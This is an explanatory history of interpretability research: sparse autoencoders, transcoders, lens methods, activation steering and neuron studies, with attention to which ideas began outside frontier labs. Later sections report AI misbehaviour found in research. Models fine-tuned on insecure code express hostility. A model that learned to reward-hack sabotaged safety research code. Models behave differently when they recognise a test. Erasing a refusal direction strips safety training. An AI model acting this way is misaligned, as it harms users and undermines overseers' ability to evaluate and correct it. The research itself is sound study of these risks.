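At the end of April 2023, Conjecture's researchers posted a short update to their report as slides. They had had little time for the project, but the method now showed promise on extremely small language models. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so in early June another group of outsiders reproduced the experiments on artificial data and released their code for anyone to use. By then Bricken, now at Anthropic, had also replicated those experiments.

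Bricken and colleagues recount that Logan Riggs trained an autoencoder on one MLP layer of a six-layer model and found features that seemed interpretable, such as one for dollar signs in mathematical typesetting. Riggs then extended this to the residual stream. When Hoagy Cunningham used a language model to score the features, they scored much higher than neurons. Most of this outside work appeared as forum posts in June and July.

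In September 2023 the group brought its results together in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The five authors listed affiliations with EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, a safety organisation where Sharkey, who supervised the project, by then worked. None listed a frontier lab, but people at the labs helped them. OpenAI provided free use of its models, members of its interpretability team discussed the experiments with them, and Adam Jermyn, one of the main contributors to Anthropic's paper, commented on a draft.

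### The two papers of autumn 2023

*Towards Monosemanticity* appeared on October 4. Both groups had trained autoencoders with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty, but almost everything else differed.

| | Outside paper, September 2023 | Anthropic's paper, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 6 and 24 layers | A purpose-built model with 1 layer |
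| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 dimensions | 512 MLP neurons |
| Activation vectors used to train the SAE | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size | Half to 8 times the number of dimensions | 1 to 256 times the number of neurons, or 512 to 131,072 features |
| Encoder and decoder directions | The same | Learned separately |
| Dead features | Left alone | Reset during training |
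| Main tests | Automated scoring and a task about names | Human and automated scoring, and detailed studies of single features |

The outsiders studied larger models than Anthropic did. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, posted three days later by one of Cunningham's co-authors, estimates that Anthropic's transformer had only about 200,000 parameters outside its vocabulary tables. The outsiders' two Pythia models have 19 million and 300 million by the same count. Anthropic put its resources into the autoencoder, which it trained on at least 160 times as much data. A training run for the outside paper took less than an hour on a single GPU.

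For their main test, Cunningham and colleagues used a method that OpenAI had published earlier that year. GPT-4 reads passages where a feature is active and describes what the feature seems to respond to. GPT-3.5 then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers of Pythia-70M but shrank with depth and had almost vanished by the last layer.

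The researchers also intervened on the features, because a feature can have a good description without the model using it. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should answer "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, copied some of the feature values into the original run, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the altered sentence. They needed fewer and smaller edits with SAE features than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This is good evidence that the features affect the model's predictions on that task. But the SAEs lost a lot of information. Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40.

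Anthropic studied a much simpler model in much greater depth. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When Bricken and colleagues held the feature at its maximum, the model began to write in Arabic script. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the one that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The team chose examples like this because they are easy to check, so it also needed evidence about ordinary features.

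One author scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the scorer could not even guess what the neuron represented. With 4,096 features, the reconstruction preserved 79% of what the MLP layer contributed to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. The team also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Apart from features for single tokens, they could interpret little of what it found, so the features in the real model do not simply reflect patterns in the text.

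The two papers strengthened each other. A critic could have objected that Anthropic's result held only for a model too small to be interesting, and Bricken and colleagues answer by citing others who had found interpretable features in models with several layers. The outside paper relied heavily on automated scores, and Anthropic's blind scoring by a person gave readers a reason to trust the general finding. In 2023, two groups with different models and data had reached the same conclusion, though later work raised doubts about how much SAEs can explain.

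### Applying the four checks to sparse autoencoders

Outside researchers published the basic method almost ten months before Anthropic's paper and applied it to substantial language models a few weeks before it. The lead of a few weeks is little evidence of influence, because Anthropic's paper presents features from 90 dictionaries and could hardly have been planned and carried out in that time. Anthropic had plenty of time to respond to Conjecture's earlier report, but the comment under the report suggests that Anthropic was already training autoencoders when it came out.

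Each side credited the other. Bricken and colleagues call their autoencoder "similar to Sharkey, et al." and write that Sharkey's team "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", which Anthropic was then exploring as one of several options. They also describe the outside reports as a response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Conjecture's report does open by presenting Anthropic's results as the motivation for its search. Cunningham and colleagues name Conjecture's report as their motivation. The co-author who compared the two papers thought both teams had followed Sharkey's lead, but did not know how directly the report had inspired Anthropic.

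Anthropic began this period with all three strategies and ended with one, but it gives its own reasons for the change. Its researchers had tried to train models without superposition and found that neurons could still have several meanings. A model with one neuron, which is either on or off, shows why. Suppose four situations, A to D, are equally common and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must give equal probability to three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always gives equal probability to two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

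Anthropic also tried more sophisticated dictionary learning algorithms. It preferred the autoencoder because autoencoders could handle very large datasets, and because a stronger algorithm might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot use. These reasons don't depend on any outside result. But Conjecture had shown publicly that the simplest version was enough on artificial data, and Bricken had checked this personally, so the result very likely influenced Anthropic's choice.

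Sharkey estimated that Conjecture's report saved the research agenda on superposition between 0.1 and 4 months. Nobody can verify that figure, but Sharkey had little reason to understate it, and it fits the evidence that Anthropic was already close. The report mattered more to other outsiders, who reproduced it, rewrote its code and built a paper on it with Sharkey's help. Sharkey also saw the episode as partial support for Conjecture's then policy of publishing rough results quickly. That seems fair, because outsiders couldn't build on Anthropic's similar work while it was unpublished.

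The case for Anthropic as leader rests mainly on its work on toy models, which persuaded outsiders to look for features in superposition, and its 2023 paper, which set off the wave of follow-ups described earlier. Between the two, people inside and outside Anthropic were developing the method, but outsiders were ahead in public work on it.

### Why transcoders make tracing possible

An SAE can show which features are present at a given point in a network, but not how the network computed them. Suppose researchers find a "Texas" feature in an early layer and an "Austin" feature in the output of a later MLP. Thousands of neurons, each with its own threshold, lie between the two. How much "Texas" contributes to "Austin" depends on which of those neurons other features have switched on, so it varies by input.

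A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input x and tries to reproduce the MLP's output y:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_i

Each feature now has an encoder vector e, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector d, which writes to it. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much an earlier feature s adds to the score of a later feature t:

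contribution = f_s × (d_s · e_t)

The strength f_s depends on the input, but the product in brackets depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input.

As an invented example, suppose that on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Texas" feature has strength 3 and writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8), while the "Austin" feature reads with the vector (1, 0.5). The dot product of the two vectors is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so "Texas" contributes 3 × 1 = 3. A "capital" feature with strength 2 writes in the direction (0, 1) and contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, for a total of 4. If "Austin" needs a score above 2 to become active, it switches off when researchers remove "Texas" but stays on when they remove "capital". Researchers can test these predictions on the original model.

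In real transformers, attention and normalisation complicate this calculation. Researchers record the attention pattern and the scaling factors for a given prompt and treat them as constants, which makes the remaining connections between features simple sums. Because these values are fixed, the resulting graph shows what information moved but not why.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's main paper on the method, illustrates this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model correctly continues with "Sally". The graph links this answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which the model attends to that word because it followed "Aunt".

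### How transcoders passed between Anthropic and outsiders

The idea behind transcoders was public before anyone developed it into a method for tracing circuits. A 2023 code repository by Li and colleagues contained a version of it. In January 2024, Anthropic reported early experiments on three ways to predict a network's later activations from earlier ones. One of these predicted an MLP's output from the residual stream before the MLP, so it was effectively a transcoder, though Anthropic did not call it that. It produced interpretable features. Anthropic could not yet say whether they were better than SAE features, but said the main benefit was that they made it much easier to analyse circuits, meaning how features combine to produce behaviour. In March, Anthropic published another note on using features to find circuits.

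Dunefsky's forum post *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (April 30, 2024) described transcoders as an "occasionally-discussed variant of SAEs". The full paper, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), followed in June. It describes the idea as "proposed, but not explored" in Anthropic's update and Li's repository. This slightly understates Anthropic's work, since Anthropic had trained some transcoders, but nobody had published a careful test.

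Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. They also worked out how to split each contribution into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not, and used this method to trace circuits. They released their code and a transcoder for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small.

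The project had mixed origins. Dunefsky and colleagues did the work through MATS, with Dunefsky and Chlenski as fellows and Nanda, from Google DeepMind, as mentor. They also thank Joshua Batson, a co-author of Anthropic's January note, for the discussion that inspired them to study transcoders. So Anthropic influenced the project through a conversation, which publication dates don't show, as well as through its published note.

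Anthropic then built on the outside version. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs and wrote that the core logic for constructing them was "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues. They also credited Ge and colleagues, who had independently used transcoders for similar graphs. Anthropic's main additions were the cross-layer transcoder, a better way to remove unimportant parts of the graph, and an interface for exploring the remaining parts. Anthropic also included error nodes, which mark where the transcoder failed to reproduce the model's activations, so readers can see how much a graph leaves unexplained.

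The scale was also new. Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the largest transcoder for a smaller 18-layer research model replaced all of that model's MLPs, the predicted next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. Because the replacement is imperfect, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors on the prompt for each graph and check the proposed steps by changing features in the original model.

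For transcoders, the four checks give a different result than for SAEs. The dates allow influence in both directions, because Anthropic's note came three months before Dunefsky's first post, and the outside paper came nine months before *Circuit Tracing*. Each side credited the other on a central point. Anthropic also changed its practice, choosing transcoders over SAEs for tracing circuits and adopting a procedure that outsiders had already tested. It said it chose transcoders because SAEs break down what a model represents, not what it computes.

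Anthropic would probably have reached attribution graphs without the paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. By March 2024 it had trained transcoders, recognised their main advantage and begun to look for circuits made of features. The paper most likely saved Anthropic time and gave it more confidence in the approach. It is harder to judge whether Dunefsky and colleagues would have taken up transcoders without Batson's suggestion, because Li's repository had already made the idea public.

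By 2025, it was also becoming hard to say whether some of the expertise belonged to independent researchers or to the labs. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the outside paper on SAEs, co-wrote *Circuit Tracing* at Anthropic.

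## Which research directions began outside the labs and were taken up by them?

Researchers working mostly or entirely outside the frontier labs published the founding results on the logit lens, steering with activation directions, and emergent misalignment, and labs later built on each of them. It is less clear who started the work on SAEs and transcoders, because it moved so quickly between Anthropic and outside researchers.

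A sceptic might object that the labs would have developed these ideas anyway, that the outsiders had ties to a lab, or that an older academic method came first. The last objection gives little reason to credit the labs, because if a university group had an idea before a blogger did, the idea still came from outside the labs.

### The logit lens

All lens methods rely on the observation that a model's output layer can also partly decode the vectors in its middle layers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tested this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using a method called the logit lens. A model's final vector is h_ℓ, the vector at layer ℓ, plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions and decodes h_ℓ as if the model had stopped at layer ℓ.

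The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense, but later layers produced plausible predictions of the next token, which improved with depth. When GPT-2 was given the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, its middle layers predicted "million" after "model with 175". After "an aut" they predicted "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction was usually among the leading candidates. An exception was a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", where the model arrived at the second "plasma" only in the last few layers, although it could have copied the word from earlier in the sentence. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain.

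A group at National Taiwan University had used nearly the same technique some months earlier. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020), Kao, Wu and colleagues fed the middle layers of BERT, an older language model, into its output layer. In most of the models they tried, this recovered more than 80% of the input tokens. They concluded that neighbouring layers must be similar enough to duplicate, and duplicated layers to make the models deeper, which raised scores on a question-answering benchmark by about one point.

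Kao and colleagues had applied an output layer to middle layers before nostalgebraist did, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the blog post. They saw the input reappear because BERT learns to reconstruct the text it is given. GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, and its middle layers almost never resembled the input. The blog post used the technique to watch a prediction form, and later researchers took up that use.

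The logit lens worked badly on many other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens was also biased. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction over a large sample of text differed from the model's own average prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

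Their remedy was to train a small translator for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ accounts for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the final layer. Training adjusts both until the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. A full set of translators took less than an hour to train on one machine with eight GPUs.

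The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted the next token better at every depth. Belrose and colleagues checked whether it used the same information as the model by erasing directions from one layer of Pythia-410M. The directions with the largest effect on the lens also tended to have the largest effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In a practical test, the lens detected malicious instructions hidden in prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a simpler statistical method did at least as well on all but one.

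The eight authors came from EleutherAI, the non-profit FAR AI and three universities, and none listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. They thanked nostalgebraist for discussions that led to the paper.

Anthropic's paper on the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, credits two methods from outside the frontier labs, the logit lens for the premise and the tuned lens for the idea of a separate linear map for each layer. It also relates its averaged Jacobian to work by Hernandez and colleagues, an academic group that had used one to study how models recall facts.

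Anthropic's own contribution was to combine them, and it reports that using an averaged Jacobian instead of a trained predictor was important to its results. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the tuned lens therefore does best by showing "8" as early as it can, even at layers where the model is still working with "spider". The Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the answer, so it can show "spider".

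A lab would probably have found the logit lens soon anyway, since it takes one extra matrix multiplication and two outside parties found it within a year. The later steps were less obvious. Between 2020 and 2026, outsiders worked out in public where the lens failed and how to correct it. Anthropic started from their corrections and produced the most striking result, but outsiders had posed the question and supplied most of the method.

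### Steering with activation directions

A lens reads activations, whereas steering changes them. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a very cheap way to do it. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. Then they add the difference while the model works on something else:

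steering vector = h("Love") − h("Hate")

new activation = old activation + c × steering vector

The number c sets the strength. In an invented example, the first of two coordinates records sentiment and the second records subject matter. "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (−1, 1), so the difference is (4, 0), and whatever the prompts have in common cancels out. If "I hate you because" gives (−2, 5), adding the vector with c = 1 produces (2, 5), which reverses the sentiment and keeps the subject the same. In the real experiment, GPT-2's output described the person as disgusting without the vector and as beautiful with it.

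In a more systematic test, Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings. Steering at the best layer made the model write about weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without steering. Practical gains were smaller. On a benchmark of prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, steering lowered one model's toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 and made its writing less fluent. For the newer Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. The method attracted attention mainly because it needed only two prompts and no training.

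As Turner and colleagues themselves explain, steering has a long academic history. By 2016, image-generation researchers could add a smile to a face by shifting activations in one direction. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues steered a language model with a separately trained classifier, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues extracted "steering vectors" by running a separate optimisation for each one. Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard independently developed a method close to Turner's in 2023 and used it to make models more truthful.

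This history weakens Turner's claim to priority but strengthens that of outsiders as a group, since Li's work would have shown much the same thing if Turner's team had never published. One of Turner's six co-authors, Monte MacDiarmid, is listed under Anthropic. The others were independent or worked at non-profits, a university and a small research firm.

Anthropic could also have arrived at steering independently. Its 2023 experiment with the Arabic-script feature was already a form of steering, using a direction taken from an SAE. But training an SAE takes far more work than subtracting one set of activations from another, and labs later relied on the subtraction method too.

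Outsiders and lab staff soon made the method more reliable. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of examples to reduce the effect of incidental wording in any one pair. Their co-authors included Turner and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger.

### The refusal direction

The best-known result in this line concerns how chat models refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weights models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction that separates its average internal activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. When they erased this direction, the models largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused even harmless requests, and one that was asked for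 the health benefits of yoga replied that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction left most other abilities almost unchanged, which suggests that safety training had added something fairly separate from the rest of the model. It also means anyone with a model's parameters can undo that training cheaply, so the finding mattered for the debate over releasing models as well as for interpretability.

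Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack stops it from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of unclear requests, and finds a different direction for each. But steering along any of them has much the same effect, apparently because they share a core set of features.

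These results are consistent if one direction is enough to control refusal but others can control it too. Arditi and colleagues had claimed little more than that. They called their work an existence proof and said the direction's meaning was unclear, since it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

The objection about lab ties is strongest for the refusal-direction work. Arditi is listed as independent and most of the other authors as academics, but Nina Panickssery is listed under Anthropic, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the main supervisor. Panickssery, who had published the Llama 2 work under the name Rimsky, first proposed looking for a linear refusal direction while a MATS fellow in 2023. Arditi then found that erasing a single direction was enough to stop a model from refusing. An outsider therefore produced the decisive result, but with guidance that most outsiders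 don't have.

### How labs use steering

A year later Arditi, by then an Anthropic fellow, helped extend the same approach from refusal to character traits. For *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built an automated procedure that starts from a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. It generates system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, collects the model's answers, and subtracts the average activations for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

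Besides steering with the resulting vectors, the researchers fine-tuned two open-weights models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on various flawed datasets and measured how far the activations moved along each vector. This movement correlated closely with how strongly the model later showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. A developer could therefore use the vectors to detect an unwanted change in character or to screen training data before using it.

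They also tried adding the unwanted vector during training. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model can fit some training data only if its activations move 3 units in the "evil" direction. Ordinary training changes the parameters to produce that shift, which remains after training. If the researchers add the 3 units themselves, the model can fit the data without that parameter change. When they remove the vector after training, the shift is close to zero. They found that this method reduced the unwanted traits with little loss of general ability.

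Anthropic presents persona vectors as its own research, and the project ran through its fellowship programme, but only one of the five authors, Jack Lindsey, was on its research staff. The first two authors were fellows, and another was Owain Evans of the non-profit Truthful AI. Anthropic took up the outside idea partly by bringing in one of the people who had developed it.

Labs have also begun to use steering in safety tests, to see how a model behaves when it does not recognise the test. In the safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic described finding and suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so the ordinary tests had made it look slightly safer than it was. The later blackmail experiment with the Jacobian lens was based on the same reasoning.

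Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends steering to counter a model's awareness that it is being tested, because steering has different weaknesses from the usual remedy, more realistic tests. The team cites the Sonnet 4.5 work and a study by Hua and colleagues (2025), done through MATS with mentors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hua's team trained a model to write code in one style when it believed it was being tested and in another when it believed it was in real use. A steering vector taken from the model before this training made the trained model behave as if it were in real use, even when the prompt said it was being tested. This is good evidence for the method because the researchers knew how the model would behave in both situations, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

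A lab can also take up an idea and later drop it. Turner later joined Google DeepMind and worked on steering vectors for Gemini. In early 2025 Turner and colleagues reported that the vectors improved truthfulness by more than ten percentage points on one version of Gemini. On the next version, carefully written prompts worked at least as well, and the team ended the project. Steering has lasted longer in safety testing, where a prompt cannot easily stop a model from treating its situation as a test.

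### Othello-GPT

Steering and SAEs both assume that models represent concepts as directions. A 2022 academic experiment seemed to show that they sometimes don't. Kenneth Li and colleagues, at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to make legal moves although it was never shown a board. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes, which can detect only directions, were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%.

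Nanda, who had left Anthropic and was working independently, found in early 2023 that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong concepts. The model represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white.

A linear probe for disc colour fails when the model represents discs as "mine" or "theirs". Suppose one direction has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". A black disc then gives +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is to move. Over a whole game, black and white discs each give both values about equally often, so the value alone cannot separate the colours. A nonlinear probe can separate them by combining the value with whose turn it is. Once Nanda probed for "mine" and "theirs" instead of colour, linear probes worked almost perfectly.

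Bricken and colleagues singled out this "exciting exchange" in Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs, which depends on the assumption that the exchange tested. That assumption goes back at least to work on word vectors in 2013, so Anthropic did not get it from the exchange, but the exchange removed a prominent piece of evidence against it. Nanda's experience at Anthropic may well have helped by giving him a reason to suspect that a linear answer existed. Still, the puzzle came from academics, and Nanda solved it in a few days with their publicly released model, so he did not need a lab's resources.

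### Emergent misalignment

The clearest example from outside the labs is emergent misalignment, a finding about model behaviour that interpretability researchers then tried to explain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The examples did not mention ethics, politics or AI. The resulting model nevertheless gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, malicious advice and admiration for Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

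Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. In the first, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on this data did not make the model misbehave more widely, so the code itself was not responsible. The cause was apparently what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied with such requests far more often than the insecure-code model, but showed much less of the broader misbehaviour.

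The second comparison also answers the objection that earlier researchers had already found the effect. Arditi and colleagues note in their literature review that by 2023 several groups had shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the data are harmless. But a model that no longer refuses requests is different from one that expresses hostility without being asked.

The objection about lab ties is also weak, because the researchers came from Truthful AI, several universities, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other organisations outside the frontier labs. They did depend on OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o, but they also found a weaker form of the effect in open-weights models.

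OpenAI responded within four months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) opens by crediting Betley's team with the discovery. The OpenAI team first showed that the effect was not limited to training on insecure code. Training on bad advice in other subjects also produced it, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers.

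To look for an internal cause, they trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations and compared the strength of its features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Several of the features that grew most seemed to represent kinds of character. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Both results are evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment, whereas its growth during fine-tuning could have been a side effect.

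This suggests an explanation for the original finding. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. When it is fine-tuned to write treacherous code, the easiest change may be to strengthen a character that would write such code, and that character also has opinions about other things. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

Researchers outside OpenAI were looking for the cause at the same time. In June 2025, the same month as OpenAI's paper, Anna Soligo and colleagues published *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, another MATS project with mentors from Google DeepMind. They used the subtraction method from steering research to extract a direction for misalignment from one fine-tuned open-weights model. Erasing that direction also removed most of the misbehaviour from models fine-tuned on different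 data. The two groups reached similar conclusions, although only OpenAI could examine GPT-4o's internals. Researchers inside and outside OpenAI therefore both helped explain the effect, though they had not discovered it jointly.

Anthropic's work shows that the problem extends beyond deliberately bad data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then studied it as it learned to cheat on tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. The model also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, and it tried to sabotage AI safety research code 12% of the time. MacDiarmid had been the Anthropic member of Turner's steering team.

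The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Anthropic has said that it uses this technique in training Claude. The technique closely resembles Betley's comparison with the security class, where a legitimate reason for the insecure code had the same protective effect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists emergent misalignment among the behaviours worth studying, and proposes testing whether researchers can make fine-tuning produce only the narrow fault without changing the data.

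Outside researchers probably brought the discovery of emergent misalignment forward by months, and perhaps by longer. Anthropic's result suggests that labs would eventually have run into the effect, since a model can pick up the underlying habit in ordinary training, but they might not have recognised it. A lab that saw a model become hostile after a long training run would have had many possible causes to consider, whereas Betley's team had changed one thing. The team found the effect by accident, while testing whether models can describe habits they have acquired in fine-tuning. Before publishing, it asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated this one highly surprising, so it is unlikely that a lab was about to publish the same thing.

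## Who started the 2026 return to studying single neurons?

Most of the field had abandoned the study of single neurons, largely because of evidence from the labs. In October and November 2026, the start-up Goodfire and then two researchers at Anthropic argued that people can understand most of a language model's neurons after all. By then the non-profit Transluce had been publishing on neurons for two years.

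### Why the field gave up on neurons

The neuron in *Zoom In* that fired for both cat faces and car fronts came from an image model, but two lab studies in 2023 suggested that neurons in language models were even harder to interpret. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. OpenAI tested GPT-2's neurons with the automated scoring that Cunningham and colleagues later applied to SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay that set off the recent debate, says about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Its author, Nick Cammarata, had started the OpenAI project.

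Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Its summary for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, described uninterpretable neurons as a serious roadblock. Most researchers attributed the problem to superposition, which implied that they had to train a second network, such as an SAE, to interpret the first.

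The labs kept working from that assumption. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presented models trained to be easier to trace, on the grounds that an ordinary network's dense web of connections is hard to decipher. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Nicholas Turner, Wu and Batson, was still based on the premise that each neuron contributes to several features.

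The 2023 scores were weaker evidence than this consensus suggests. Both came from small, already outdated models, and both depended on finding a pattern in the text that made a neuron fire. Even when no pattern was found, the neuron could still have a consistent effect on the model's output.

### Transluce's descriptions and the two poles of a neuron

In October 2024 Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in the open-weights model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built on OpenAI's 2023 method. They had a language model write 25 candidate descriptions of each neuron's behaviour and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity on other passages. Producing all the descriptions cost about $21,000.

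On 100 randomly chosen neurons, predictions based on Transluce's automated descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real activity, compared with 0.55 for those based on a human expert's descriptions. The model that made the predictions had been trained on similar automated descriptions, which may have given the automated ones an advantage. With a model that had no such training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. OpenAI's average in 2023 was 0.151, though for a different model and different text. Most of Transluce's test passages activated the neuron very strongly, so the scores are poor evidence of how well the descriptions predict weaker activity.

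Transluce described each neuron twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones. Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g · z) × (u · z)

Here z is the MLP's input vector, and g and u are learned weight vectors. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. If g · z is 3, the gate's value is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u · z is 2 and about −5.7 when u · z is −2.

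The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream. An activation of 5.7 moves the stream along w, and −5.7 moves it equally far in the opposite direction. The two signs, or poles, can therefore have different causes and opposite effects. One neuron in Transluce's database had positive activations on phrases such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast", and negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest. Someone who read both sets of passages together might see only unrelated place names.

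Counting each pole separately can make a model appear cleaner, because a neuron with one meaning at each pole counts as two clean poles instead of one neuron with two meanings. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would be clean at both.

### Circuits made of neurons

Transluce's next step was to test whether researchers could trace a computation through neurons without training transcoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that could make a verb agree with its subject. They kept the neurons in the set, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

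faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (gap in the full model − gap with no neurons)

The gap is the difference between the scores for the right and wrong verb forms. Suppose the full model scores "are" 5 points above "is" after "The parents", and fixing every neuron at its average reduces the gap to 1. If a circuit of 200 neurons produces a gap of 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons to see whether the model lost the ability.

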